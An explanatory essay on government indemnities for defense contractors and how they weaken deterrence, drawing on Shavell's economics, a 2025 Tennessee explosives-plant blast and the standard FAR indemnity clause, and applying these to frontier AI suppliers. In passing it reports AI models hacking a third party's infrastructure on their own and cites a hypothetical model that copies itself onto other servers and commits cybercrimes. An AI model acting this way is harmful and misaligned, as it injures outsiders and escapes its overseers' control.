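# Government Indemnities for AI Contractors and Their Effect on Deterrence

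## What is a government indemnity, and which penalties can it touch?

A government indemnity is a state's promise to pay losses or legal claims that would otherwise fall on a company working for it. In the typical case, as the law professor Frank Grad describes it in *Contractual Indemnification of Government Contractors*, an outsider injured by the contract work claims against the contractor, and the government pays. Most indemnities concern nuclear material, rockets and explosives, but Grad's survey of American statutes also includes some for swine flu vaccination, toxic-waste cleanup and artworks. The main American authority for indemnities in defense work is Public Law 85-804 of 1958, while the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents.

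Lawsuits and fines exist partly to deter companies from being careless. A promise to pay a company's damages and fines might weaken that deterrence. How much it does so depends first on which costs the promise covers, since a single accident creates several, and different people have to pay them.

### One explosion and its bills

On the morning of October 10, 2025, explosions destroyed a building at Accurate Energetic Systems (AES), a company of about 140 employees in McEwen, Tennessee, that makes explosives for military and civilian buyers. All 16 people inside died. *Fatal Explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems* (2026), an interim account by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, describes how operators there melted TNT-based explosives in steam-heated kettles and poured them by hand into tubes to make charges for mining, demolition and avalanche control. The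 building held about 24,600 pounds of explosives that morning.

AES put its property damage at roughly $4.3 million. The owner bears that loss, or its insurer does if a policy covers it. The company also lost the only building where it could make this product.

Tennessee's workplace-safety regulator then imposed a civil penalty of $3,133,900 on AES in April 2026. According to Broderick's *$3 million in penalties issued to AES following six-month TOSHA investigation*, $3 million of this was for 59 violations that the regulator classed as willful. AES disputed the findings. Unless it gets the penalty reduced, the company owes the whole sum to the state, and none of it compensates the families.

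CBS News' *Dozens of safety violations found at Tennessee munitions factory* reported that two of the families had each demanded far more, $150 million. According to their lawyer, AES replied that their only remedy was workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits for workplace injuries regardless of fault. If AES is right, the families must absorb any loss beyond those benefits. NewsChannel 5's *Judge denies AES motion to dismiss in wrongful death lawsuits* reported in the autumn of 2026 that a judge had let the wrongful-death suits go ahead. If the families win, they can collect only from AES and any liability insurers it has.

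AES could also have lost customers after the blast, but it kept at least one, the Army. On January 30, 2026, less than four months after the blast and before the regulator had published its findings, the Army chose AES as one of three companies to compete for orders under a $377.7 million contract for explosive charges. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2026), a reprint of the Pentagon's contract announcements, lists the award.

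An indemnity probably played no part in this. The building made commercial products, and a US defense indemnity covers only losses from a risk that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. *Defense Contracting* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, counted no indemnity requests to the Army in fiscal years 2008 through 2022. If the same blast had happened in a building filling an indemnified Army order, the federal government would have covered some of the bills and left the others in McEwen.

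### Five kinds of exposure

Governments write indemnities mainly for third-party damages, meaning compensation owed to people outside the contract. A contractor's own employees count as outsiders, so the families' claims are third-party claims. In the imagined case, AES's insurers would pay first and the Army would pay the rest. GAO found that American procurement rules require no dollar ceiling on the government's share. Officials told GAO that if a claim exceeded the money the Pentagon had available, the department would probably ask Congress for a special appropriation, so a family might wait some time for a large payment.

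An indemnity can also waive the government's own claims against a contractor. If an explosion at the contractor's plant wrecks Army property, the government absorbs the loss instead of pursuing the contractor. Under the standard clause that GAO quotes, the contractor loses this protection if willful misconduct or bad faith by its senior managers caused the loss. The 59 willful violations at AES would not settle whether this exception applies, because a regulator can find a company's conduct willful without showing that a particular senior manager acted in bad faith.

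Civil penalties, the fines that a regulator or court imposes without a criminal conviction, are a poor fit for the indemnity scheme. GAO describes the coverage as extending to claims, losses or damages, and a fine is not obviously any of these. Covering fines would also be odd policy. If the Army had covered the McEwen fine, federal taxpayers would have paid Tennessee $3.1 million because a company had broken safety rules, and the company would have paid none of it.

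Yet the fine was a small part of what AES stood to lose. The families' lawyers call it the largest workplace-safety penalty in Tennessee's history, but each of the two $150 million demands was nearly 48 times as large. A verdict could be far lower than the opening demands. Even so, an indemnity that covered damages but not fines could remove most of the contractor's financial risk. A rule that contractors must pay their own fines therefore preserves less deterrence than it seems to, at least where fines are as small as this one.

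Criminal fines and punitive damages are openly meant to punish. A criminal fine follows a conviction and goes to the state. A court adds punitive damages to compensation when the defendant behaved especially badly, and they usually go to the victim. Because the same plaintiff wins both ordinary and punitive damages in a single judgment, an indemnity that covers third-party claims without separating the two leaves room for dispute over whether the government has agreed to pay the punitive damages as well.

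The remaining exposure is the loss of government business. A government can debar a contractor, excluding it from public contracts for a time, or stop buying from it. An indemnity cannot restore a lost customer, so in principle this threat remains even under the most generous indemnity. In practice, it depends on what the agency wants. AES won its place on the Army contract while investigators were still at work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had committed no comparable safety failure when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. That label threatened to shut its products out of defense contracting and put hundreds of millions of dollars in existing contracts in doubt, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A federal judge in California blocked the label, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September 2026,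 another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that November. Losing government business can be a heavy sanction, but these two cases give little reason to think it reliably follows carelessness.

### How an indemnity differs from its neighbors

Several other arrangements keep a contractor from paying the full cost of an accident, and people often confuse them in public debate. They differ in whether the victim gets money and in what the contractor still pays.

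| Arrangement | Does the victim get paid? | Does the contractor bear any cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Yes, if the claim succeeds | Only what the contract leaves with it, such as a deductible or an excluded loss |
| Immunity | Often not, unless someone else is liable | None for the barred claim |
| Liability cap | Up to the ceiling | Up to the ceiling |
| Commercial insurance | Up to the policy limit, then from the contractor's own assets | Premiums, deductibles and losses above the limit |
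| Reimbursement of costs | Yes; the contractor pays, then bills the government | Any cost the government refuses to allow |
| Expected bailout | Perhaps, depending on the terms of the rescue | Impossible to know in advance |

Indemnity and immunity can both leave a contractor paying nothing, but their effects on the victim are nearly opposite. Grad explains that an American contractor that follows the government's specifications can often escape liability for a defective design, and that the injured person must then bear the loss unless the government has agreed to be sued. He gives the example of Navy pilots who died after ejecting from burning aircraft with faulty equipment. As Grad reads the appeals court's decision, neither the Navy nor the manufacturer could be held liable.

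However, contractors cannot count on such protection. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million jury verdict against the defense contractor CACI for harm from services it provided under government direction. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposed internal policy for AI companies, cites the case as a warning but notes that no court has yet held an AI provider liable on a comparable theory.

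The AES defense is somewhere between an immunity and a cap. If workers' compensation is the only remedy, the families get some money, but the scheme fixes the amount and no jury can raise it.

Commercial insurance is the closest thing to an indemnity, and it differs mainly in what the contractor has to do to get it. Insurers told GAO that a contractor with a record of large losses may pay more or get less cover. Insurers also attach conditions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they cannot otherwise insure their buildings. A government that indemnifies a contractor could also charge a premium and send inspectors, but a promise to indemnify does not by itself require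 the government to do either.

Cost reimbursement is more routine than indemnity. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable expenses as they arise, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. Under a fixed-price contract, such as the one AES won in January 2026, the contractor receives a set price and absorbs any overrun. Either kind of contract can include an indemnity, which can remain in force after the contract ends. In April 2023, a court ordered the US government to reimburse oil companies for certain environmental cleanup costs from Second World War aviation-fuel contracts, because those contracts contained an indemnity provision.

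Unlike an indemnity, a bailout involves no promise. The company can only guess that the state would rescue it, perhaps because it is the only supplier of something the military needs. That guess can make the company less careful, just as a written indemnity can, but without the deductibles, exclusions and misconduct rules that a contract could include. Refusing an indemnity to a company that the state could not let fail may therefore leave the government with much of the same risk on worse terms.

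### Why governments agree to pay

The usual justification for an indemnity begins with the limits of private insurance. According to GAO, insurers will cover products that could involve unusually hazardous risks only in limited circumstances. They routinely exclude nuclear work, and they do not expect to cover classified programs because they cannot see enough to judge the risk. The market is also small, with about 25 insurers serving American defense contractors, each covering part of a shared policy.

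All six prime contractors for NASA's Space Launch System rocket and Orion spacecraft relied on the same insurers. The insurers at first wanted to withdraw because one accident could bring claims under several policies at once. NASA, the contractors and the insurers then put together a single policy for the whole project, and NASA indemnified the risk above the policy's limit.

The other difficulty is the size of the possible loss. GAO reports that insurers, contractors and the government are all unable to consistently model the likelihood or cost of a catastrophic accident, and that one incident could exhaust a company's insurance and other resources. A cautious board might well turn such work down. Contractors say they would, and although they have an interest in saying so, their conduct provides some evidence for it. Contractor officials told GAO that while the Navy was negotiating an indemnity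 for missiles carried on its Virginia-class submarines, they declined to order parts that take a long time to make, on a program that was already late.

The state wants the submarines, and an indemnity gets the work started without any immediate payment. The promise can cost very little. The defense agencies that GAO surveyed reported no payments under their main indemnity authorities in 15 years. But it could also become very expensive, since nobody knows the total the Pentagon might owe. Victims have an interest in the indemnity too, because a judgment against a bankrupt company is worth little to them.

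But a penalty may not deter a company if someone else pays it. A year after the blast, WKMS's *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st century explosion* (2026) quoted Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, as saying that the McEwen fine "should be a deterrent to businesses going forward." He was assuming that the business pays. If it doesn't, it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. However, a judgment-proof company, meaning one too poor to pay for the harm it could do, was already ignoring part of the cost of that harm.

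Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The question of government indemnity arises now for its suppliers because they have become military contractors and their products can already harm third parties. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes Anthropic as a military contractor, and *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (Spencer Fane, 2026) reports that one company's models hacked a third party's infrastructure on their own in the summer of 2026. Insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI companies, and OpenAI is reportedly limited to about $300 million of cover. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act.

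## When does an indemnity make a contractor less careful?

Economists usually assume that a firm takes a precaution when it costs less than the resulting fall in the firm's own expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. From society's point of view, the firm should also count other people's losses. Liability gives it a financial reason to do so by making it pay for the harm it does to others. An indemnity weakens that incentive, but only to the extent that the firm would actually have paid.

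Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of this theory in the 1980s. His *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) models a firm that spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. But the firm can lose no more than its assets y, so it minimizes x + p(x) × min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two. An indemnity replaces min(y, h) with the part of the loss that the contract leaves with the firm. If the government pays everything, the second term disappears, and the firm's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on care.

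### One precaution, several firms

Suppose a contractor's work carries a 0.2% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to outsiders. For $60 million a year, the contractor could cut that chance to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, so the precaution would save society more than it costs. Suppose also that the firm must compensate outsiders for any harm it causes, even if it was careful (strict liability), and that it cares only about its expected profit. Whether it takes the precaution then depends on how much of that $100 million reduction in harm it would otherwise have to pay for itself.

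| The contractor's position | Its yearly gain from the precaution | Does it spend the $60 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity, $100 billion or more at stake | $100 million | Yes |
| No indemnity, $50 billion at stake | $50 million | No |
| Full indemnity, free or for a flat fee | Nothing | No |
| Indemnity for everything above the first $1 billion | $1 million | No |
| Full indemnity, for a fee equal to the expected loss | $100 million | Yes |

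The firm with $50 billion at stake and no indemnity has the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (1986) analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. It treats a $100 billion accident as a $50 billion one because it cannot lose more than it has. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, and then spend too little on safety.

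The $50 billion firm would skip the precaution with or without an indemnity, so the indemnity does not cause that omission, but it would cause others. If the precaution cost $30 million, for example, the firm would buy it without an indemnity and skip it with one.

How much an indemnity reduces a firm's care therefore depends on how much the firm stood to lose without it. The precaution is worth only $500,000 a year to a startup with $500 million, so an indemnity removes almost no incentive to buy it. For a contractor that could pay $100 billion, an indemnity removes the whole reason to buy the precaution.

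Care does, however, cost a judgment-proof firm slightly less, because if an accident bankrupts the firm, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. Shavell credits the economist T. Randolph Beard with this point and adds that it matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the saving is about $60,000 a year, which is too little to change the result.

The kind of liability matters much more. Suppose that the firm has to pay only if it was negligent, and that courts would regard skipping the precaution as negligence. Spending $60 million would then free the $50 billion firm from liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only halved the chance of having to pay. The firm would avoid a 0.2% chance of losing $50 billion, which is worth $100 million a year, so it would buy the precaution. Shavell proved more generally that under a negligence rule, firms begin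 to take proper care while their assets are still below the harm they could do. In the example, the firm needs more than $60 billion at stake before it buys the precaution under strict liability, but only $30 billion under negligence.

An indemnity that covers negligence can therefore make the $50 billion firm much less careful, because the firm no longer buys a precaution it would otherwise have bought. But this assumes that courts can tell what the proper precaution was, which is hard with a new technology.

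Shavell also separates care from the decision to do dangerous work at all. Even with the precaution, the work in the example costs society $160 million a year ($60 million in safety spending and $100 million in expected harm), so it is worth doing only if its benefits are larger. A fully indemnified firm will take it on for any profit. The government, as the customer, can decline to order work that isn't worth doing. But the agency has to count the expected harm as a cost, which is easy to leave out because the indemnity requires no payment today.

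### Charging for the promise

One natural remedy is a retained loss, the part of any loss that the contractor must pay itself. A deductible the contractor can afford gives it very little reason to guard against a catastrophe. The deductible would have to exceed $60 billion to make the firm buy the precaution, and the $50 billion firm does not have that much. If the contractor instead paid a percentage of the loss, its share would have to exceed 60%. In general, the share must exceed the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents.

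Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives a simple example. A $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%, preventing $3,000 of expected harm. Someone who insures $60,000 of the liability and bears the other $40,000 will still take the precaution, because it reduces his own expected loss by $1,200. He may well prefer this to full cover, which would leave him no reason to be careful and so raise the fair premium from $4,200 to $10,000. A contractor who can have a full indemnity for free saves no premium by accepting partial cover and so would not choose it, which removes one of the ordinary checks on moral hazard in private insurance.

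A $1 billion deductible still gives the firm some reason to be careful, because it pays for smaller accidents itself and these are usually more common. If the same precaution also lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by six percentage points, the deductible would be enough to justify it for the firm. Whether precautions against ordinary accidents also prevent catastrophes depends on the technology.

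A fee equal to the expected loss works much better in theory. The firm pays $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so spending $60 million saves $100 million. That is twice the incentive the $50 billion firm had with no indemnity. Shavell shows the same effect with a person who has $100,000 and might do $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he gains $100 by lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If he has $500,000 of cover and the insurer adjusts the premium to his care, the same reduction saves him $500 in premiums, so he takes account of losses he could not have paid himself.

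An indemnity whose price depends on how careful the firm is can therefore deter carelessness better than no indemnity, at least if the firm is judgment-proof. A flat fee cannot do this, however large, because the firm pays the same whether or not it is careful.

However, contractors have little reason to volunteer for a priced indemnity. The $50 billion firm faces an expected loss of $100 million a year without one, but would pay $160 million with one, made up of a $100 million fee and $60 million for the precaution. Shavell proved that a judgment-proof firm that cares only about expected money will not buy liability cover, since part of the premium would go toward losses it would never have had to pay. The government would have to make the indemnity compulsory or raise the contract price to pay for it. A fixed price increase would preserve the firm's incentive to be careful, but reimbursing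 the fee would destroy that incentive, because the firm would save nothing by lowering the fee.

The bigger difficulty is that care can be priced only if someone can observe it. Shavell first showed in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) that insurance need not weaken care if the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium, but generally does if the insurer cannot. His 1986 article gives the example of a utility with a net worth of $200 million that must buy a $1 billion liability policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them worse than if it had no policy and its own $200 million were at risk. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover reduces care to zero when the insurer cannot observe it. An indemnity can therefore leave a contractor less careful than no indemnity would, even if the government charges a premium for it.

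Nobody can tell a 0.2% yearly risk from a 0.1% risk by waiting for accidents, since these rates mean one accident in 500 years and one in 1,000. The fee would therefore have to depend on things an inspector can check, such as whether the precaution is in place. The fee needn't be exact. In the example, any discount above $60 million for having the precaution changes the firm's choice.

According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), the American government set each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. For AI developers, Trout proposes a compulsory indemnity with fees based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, and payments designed to reward honest answers. Because developers would have a reason to understate their own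 risks, one of his solutions is to ignore each developer's answer when setting its own fee. The survey might work for risks that experts understand, but the fees still would not reflect care that no one outside the company can see.

### Fines that the firm pays itself

A fine for skipping the precaution can replace the lost incentive, as long as the government does not reimburse the fine. Suppose inspectors catch the omission in a quarter of the years it happens. The fully indemnified firm saves $60 million a year by skipping the precaution, so the fine must exceed $240 million to change its choice. The $50 billion firm without an indemnity already gains $50 million a year from the precaution, so skipping it saves only $10 million and a fine above $40 million would be enough. In this example, the indemnity makes the necessary fine six times as large.

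A fine of $240 million is only just enough to make the firm take this one precaution. Shavell explains that for a firm to face the full cost of its conduct, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. Skipping the precaution causes $100 million of expected harm a year, so the fine should be $400 million. That would persuade the firm to take any equally effective precaution costing less than $100 million. He thinks actual penalties are often too low to offset the chance of escaping them.

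The timing of inspections also matters. A regulator that inspects before an accident can avoid the judgment-proof problem by imposing fines that a large company can pay, often enough to deter it. If the regulator investigated only after an accident, and always found the omission then, the firm would pay in only 0.2% of years, so the fine would have to exceed $30 billion. Tennessee fined Accurate Energetic Systems $3.1 million after its building had exploded. A penalty of that size could be a serious deterrent if inspectors often imposed it on plants that had not yet had an accident.

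### Bailouts, reputation and managers

Unlike the firm in the example, real firms may expect the state to rescue them, which lowers the amount they have at stake even before anyone signs a contract. If the $50 billion firm sees an even chance that the government would pay all its liabilities, its gain from the precaution falls from $50 million to $25 million. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, calls this "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Banking has a close parallel. Shavell notes that economists often assume government deposit insurance costs a bank the same however risky its loans are, which encourages risky lending and may make it necessary to regulate the bank's solvency.

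In his 2024 paper, Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise never to bail out a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster. If he is right, a written indemnity with a sensible fee could be better than letting firms expect a rescue for which they pay nothing.

This argument seems right for a supplier the military cannot replace, but it depends on how the rescue would work. If the state kept the company running but wiped out its shareholders, they would lose as much as in an ordinary bankruptcy and have the same reason to be careful. Relief paid to victims also may not help the company, unless it reduces what they can claim from it.

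Lawmakers can announce in advance that they will refuse a bailout. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reported that progressive Democrats in the House of Representatives had drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies. The resolution concerned a financial collapse rather than accidents, and its sponsors had not yet introduced it. Even if the House adopted it, a later Congress could still approve a bailout if a collapse occurred.

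Even with an indemnity, a firm has reason to take care to protect its reputation. Suppose that an accident would cost the fully indemnified firm $10 billion in future profits. The precaution is then worth $10 million a year to it, which would justify a cheaper precaution but not this one. Reputation alone could not justify this precaution for a firm worth $50 billion, because the loss would have to exceed $60 billion and the firm has only about $50 billion in future profits to lose.

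Customers also have more reason to punish a company for harming them than for harming strangers. Trout argues that market pressure does much less to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself onto other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. He adds that such an accident could damage the whole AI industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged the nuclear industry's. The company responsible would bear only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

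The fear of losing future government contracts may be weaker still for the largest suppliers. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, found that press reports of procurement fraud hurt the share prices of the top 100 defense contractors less than those of other firms. The study covers fraud, but a contractor that is hard to replace after a fraud is probably also hard to replace after an accident.

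The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but in practice managers decide, and their interests differ from the firm's. The precaution takes $60 million out of a manager's budget every year, and the chance that it prevents the accident during a five-year term in the job is only about one in 200. A manager whose bonus depends on annual profit might skip it even at a firm with $100 billion to lose. If so, liability was not producing the precaution, and an indemnity would do less harm than the model predicts. The firm may not be able to correct this by punishing the manager because, as Shavell points out, employees usually have far less money than the liability they can create. Trout expects overconfidence to make the problem worse in a young industry with many venture-backed startups.

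But managers can also be more cautious than their firms. A catastrophe can end a manager's career even if the company is indemnified. Some managers may also not want to hurt people. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison can work where a company's assets are too small for liability to deter it, though he notes that criminal punishment is costly for society. The model could therefore overstate or understate the effect of an indemnity at a particular firm, and we cannot tell which from theory alone.

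### Regulation in place of liability

If a regulator requires the precaution and checks for it, the firm has to take it with or without an indemnity, so regulation can partly replace liability. But regulators often know less than companies about the risks. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that a regulator cannot tell how much harm each firm might cause and must set one standard for all. The safer firms then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm responds to its own risk, but it responds too weakly if it might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

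For this reason, Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is generally best. The regulatory standard sets a minimum level of care, and the fear of liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than it requires. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone. When liability becomes weak enough, however, it no longer leads any firm to exceed the minimum, and using both has the same effect as using regulation alone.

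In Shavell's model, a free and full indemnity has the same effect as having no assets, although Shavell does not discuss indemnities there. A government that indemnifies an industry should therefore also regulate it more strictly, but it would have to know what to require. In the worked example, a regulator who had never heard of the $60 million precaution could not order it, and the indemnified firm would have no financial reason to mention it.

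Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run. For frontier AI, the first two factors seem to favor different methods, so the natural answer would be to use both. Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favors liability. But a large enough accident could cause more harm than even a very valuable developer could pay for, which favors regulation.

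In late 2026, American federal policy relied mainly on AI companies to monitor themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) described a 308-word voluntary pact under which leading developers would follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the paper that it was "no substitute for hard law." The pact might still encourage some care, since breaking a public promise can embarrass a company. But it would not replace the incentive of $100 million a year that full liability, or a properly priced indemnity, would give the contractor to take the precaution in the example.

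## How does the standard US defense indemnity work?

The standard US defense indemnity is close to the free, full indemnity in the worked example. The contractor pays no fee, and the indemnity covers accidents caused by the contractor's own negligence. These terms make more sense given that Congress and successive presidents were mainly trying to get dangerous work done.

### Two legal authorities

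*A History of Contractor Indemnification and Its Implications for Air Force Policy* (Rivera, 1986) traces defense indemnities to a law Congress passed after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which let the President make war contracts without regard to ordinary contracting rules. The law did not mention indemnities, but the Attorney General decided in 1942 that it allowed them, after the War Department asked to indemnify the owner of a dredge against enemy action.

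In April 1947, a freighter carrying 2,500 tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer for the Army exploded at Texas City, Texas, and its sister ship exploded the next morning. The disaster killed about 570 people. The government had not indemnified the fertilizer contract. According to Rivera, the victims' only compensation came from a relief act that Congress passed eight years later. The act limited each award to $25,000. The Army paid $17.1 million in all, while the lowest estimate of total claims was $300 million.

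Texas City came up repeatedly in 1958, when Congress considered a permanent version of the wartime law. The head of the Navy's shipbuilding bureau testified that he could not negotiate a contract for a nuclear submarine without an indemnity. Congress then passed Public Law 85-804, which lets the President authorize agencies to make and amend contracts without regard to other contracting laws whenever he thinks this would help the national defense. Executive Order 10789 gives this power to the Pentagon and several civilian agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department.

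The other authority, 10 U.S.C. 3861, dates from 1951 and is narrower. Only the Defense Department can use it, only for research and development contracts, and only for losses that arise directly from performing the contract. It does not cover later production of whatever the research led to.

Agencies are supposed to use the 1951 statute first for research, because Subpart 50.1 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, bars them from relying on Public Law 85-804 when they have other adequate authority. But only 34 of the 348 requests that GAO counted for fiscal years 2008 through 2022 used the 1951 statute.

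### A promise with no ceiling

The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from committing more money than Congress has appropriated. An open-ended indemnity violates it because, as GAO explained in the 1980s, nobody can know the maximum cost when the contract is signed. GAO had suggested limiting such promises to whatever money the agency had left when the loss occurred. It later conceded that this made the promise illusory, since the money might already be gone. It also conceded that one large payment could use up an agency's whole remaining budget. GAO concluded that agencies should not give open-ended indemnities without authority from Congress, and it gave similar advice to the Park Police, which wanted to sign an agreement containing one.

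Public Law 85-804 lets agencies indemnify contractors for defense work, but the 1958 order implementing it limited agencies to the money they had. *Executive Order 11610* (Nixon, 1971) removed this limit for indemnities against risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. Other commitments under the law must still stay within appropriations.

An agency that uses Public Law 85-804 to commit more than $150 million must normally notify the armed services committees of Congress and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Indemnities are also exempt from this requirement, so an agency head could take on a possible liability of $50 billion without telling Congress.

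### From request to approval

A contractor first sends the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, a definition of the risk and an explanation of how the work would expose the contractor to it. The contractor must also describe its insurance, including the insurers, limits, deductibles and exclusions.

The indemnity's coverage depends largely on what counts as unusually hazardous risk, which the two statutes do not define. Congress defined the term in a 2021 law as burning, explosion, impact or toxic release in programs such as hypersonic weapons and large rockets, but only for a reporting requirement. NASA wrote its own definition for its Space Launch System and Orion programs, specifying the mission periods and scenarios it would cover. Officials at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts, could not agree with the Navy and the Pentagon on what unusual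 risk one supplier of parts for nuclear vessels would face. According to GAO, the agency came to regard some of those parts as "non-procurable."

The same weapon can also move in and out of the category. LaPlante (2022), then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told Congress that the Navy had refused requests covering Tomahawk missiles and a new hypersonic missile because it did not consider them unusually hazardous. The Navy had indemnified work on nuclear-capable Tomahawks, which it finished retiring in 2015, and kept the Tomahawk on its indemnity list until 2018. By early 2023 it had agreed to indemnify contractors for the hypersonic missile and for both missiles as carried on submarines.

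The contracting officer reviews the request with lawyers and program staff, and can reject it. To recommend approval, the officer must submit a definition of the risk that the government and the contractor both accept, and statements that the indemnity would help the national defense, that the possible liability exceeds the financial protection reasonably available, and that the contractor is complying with the government's safety requirements.

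That safety statement is the procedure's main check on how careful a contractor is, and it comes before the indemnity takes effect. Its effectiveness depends on who reviews it. The Defense Contract Management Agency sends safety managers to contractors' sites, and they can recommend further safety requirements before the government agrees to an indemnity. The agency also has insurance specialists who can recommend that a contractor carry more insurance. But the Navy and the Defense Logistics Agency, which together received 311 of the 348 requests, told GAO they did not use these specialists.

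Only the head of the agency can approve the indemnity, whatever its expected cost. In the Navy this is the Secretary of the Navy, while an under secretary of defense decides most requests to the Defense Logistics Agency. The approving official must consider the availability and cost of private insurance and can require the contractor to carry a certain amount. The Missile Defense Agency estimated that a request takes three to six months, and the Air Force estimated eight months to a year. For nuclear work, the Navy approves whole programs once a year, and new contracts in those programs can then include the indemnity.

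Agencies must take an extra step before indemnifying sellers of anti-terrorism technology, which can include software. Under a 2002 law, the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security can separately protect these sellers from liability. The Pentagon must consider that protection first and can indemnify a seller only if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for military or intelligence activities. Civilian agencies need the White House budget director's approval to indemnify a seller.

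### The standard clause, paragraph by paragraph

Once the agency head approves, the contracting officer adds the risk definition and FAR's *52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984) to the contract.

Paragraph (a) defines the contractor's principal officials as the people who direct substantially all of its business, all of its operations at one plant, or a complete major industrial operation. A plant manager qualifies, but a shift supervisor or senior engineer usually would not.

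Paragraph (b) lists what the government covers: claims by outsiders, including the contractor's employees, for death, injury or property damage, along with reasonable legal and settlement costs for those claims; damage to the contractor's own property; and damage to government property. The list does not include fines, outsiders' financial losses where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged or put out of use, or the contractor's own lost profits. Because the contractor bears its own lost profits, it still has a reason to prevent an explosion that would stop production at its plant, but the risk of losing profits gives it no reason to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders.

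Under paragraph (c), the government pays only for losses from the risk defined in the contract, and only the part that insurance does not cover. The contractor must still pay its own deductible. Suppose an accident causes $5 billion in valid claims, and the contractor has a policy that pays up to $1 billion above a $10 million deductible. The contractor pays $10 million, its insurers pay $1 billion, and the government pays the remaining $3.99 billion. The contractor bears 0.2% of the loss, whereas in the earlier example it had to bear more than 60% for the precaution to be worth buying.

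If the contractor's insurance shrinks after the agency approves the indemnity, the government's share does not grow. If the policy in this example fell to $600 million, the contractor would owe the missing $400 million itself. The contractor therefore has a strong reason to keep its insurance but little reason to buy more, since extra cover would mostly save the government money. In a cost-reimbursement contract, an added paragraph prevents the contractor from charging the government for insurance against the defined risk unless the contracting officer required or approved it.

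Paragraph (e) lets the contractor give its subcontractors the same protection if the contracting officer agrees in writing. Under paragraph (f), the protection outlasts the contract, and the government can pay victims directly. The agency head must first find that the amount is "just and reasonable." That test could stop an inflated settlement, but it concerns the size of the payment and does not clearly let the agency head refuse to pay because the contractor was careless.

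Paragraphs (g) and (h) require the contractor to report claims promptly and hand over the relevant papers, and they let the government take control of the defense. These rules address the moral hazard that a contractor might settle too generously when the government is paying, but not the moral hazard that it might take less care to prevent accidents.

### When senior managers are to blame

Paragraph (d) withdraws part of the indemnity when a principal official causes the loss through willful misconduct or lack of good faith. Suppose a plant manager knowingly orders workers to disable a safety system, and the resulting explosion kills people nearby and destroys the plant and some Army equipment. The contractor loses its coverage for the plant, and the Army can claim against it for the equipment. But the government must still pay the neighbors' claims on the contractor's behalf.

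The government apparently cannot recover that money from the contractor by taking over the neighbors' rights to sue, a process called subrogation. Paragraph (d) removes the contractor's indemnity against government claims "other than those arising through subrogation," so on a plain reading the contractor is still indemnified against subrogation claims.

This exception comes from the 1971 order, which covers third-party claims even when the company's directors acted willfully. The order is much more generous than LaPlante's description to Congress, which was that indemnification was "predicated on" the contractor not having caused the losses through willful misconduct or lack of good faith.

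The exception protects victims, because if misconduct ended the government's promise to pay them, victims of the worst-run contractors would have the least secure compensation. But third-party claims are the cost of a catastrophe most likely to exceed what a company can pay, and the clause removes the financial threat of those claims even for deliberate wrongdoing by senior managers.

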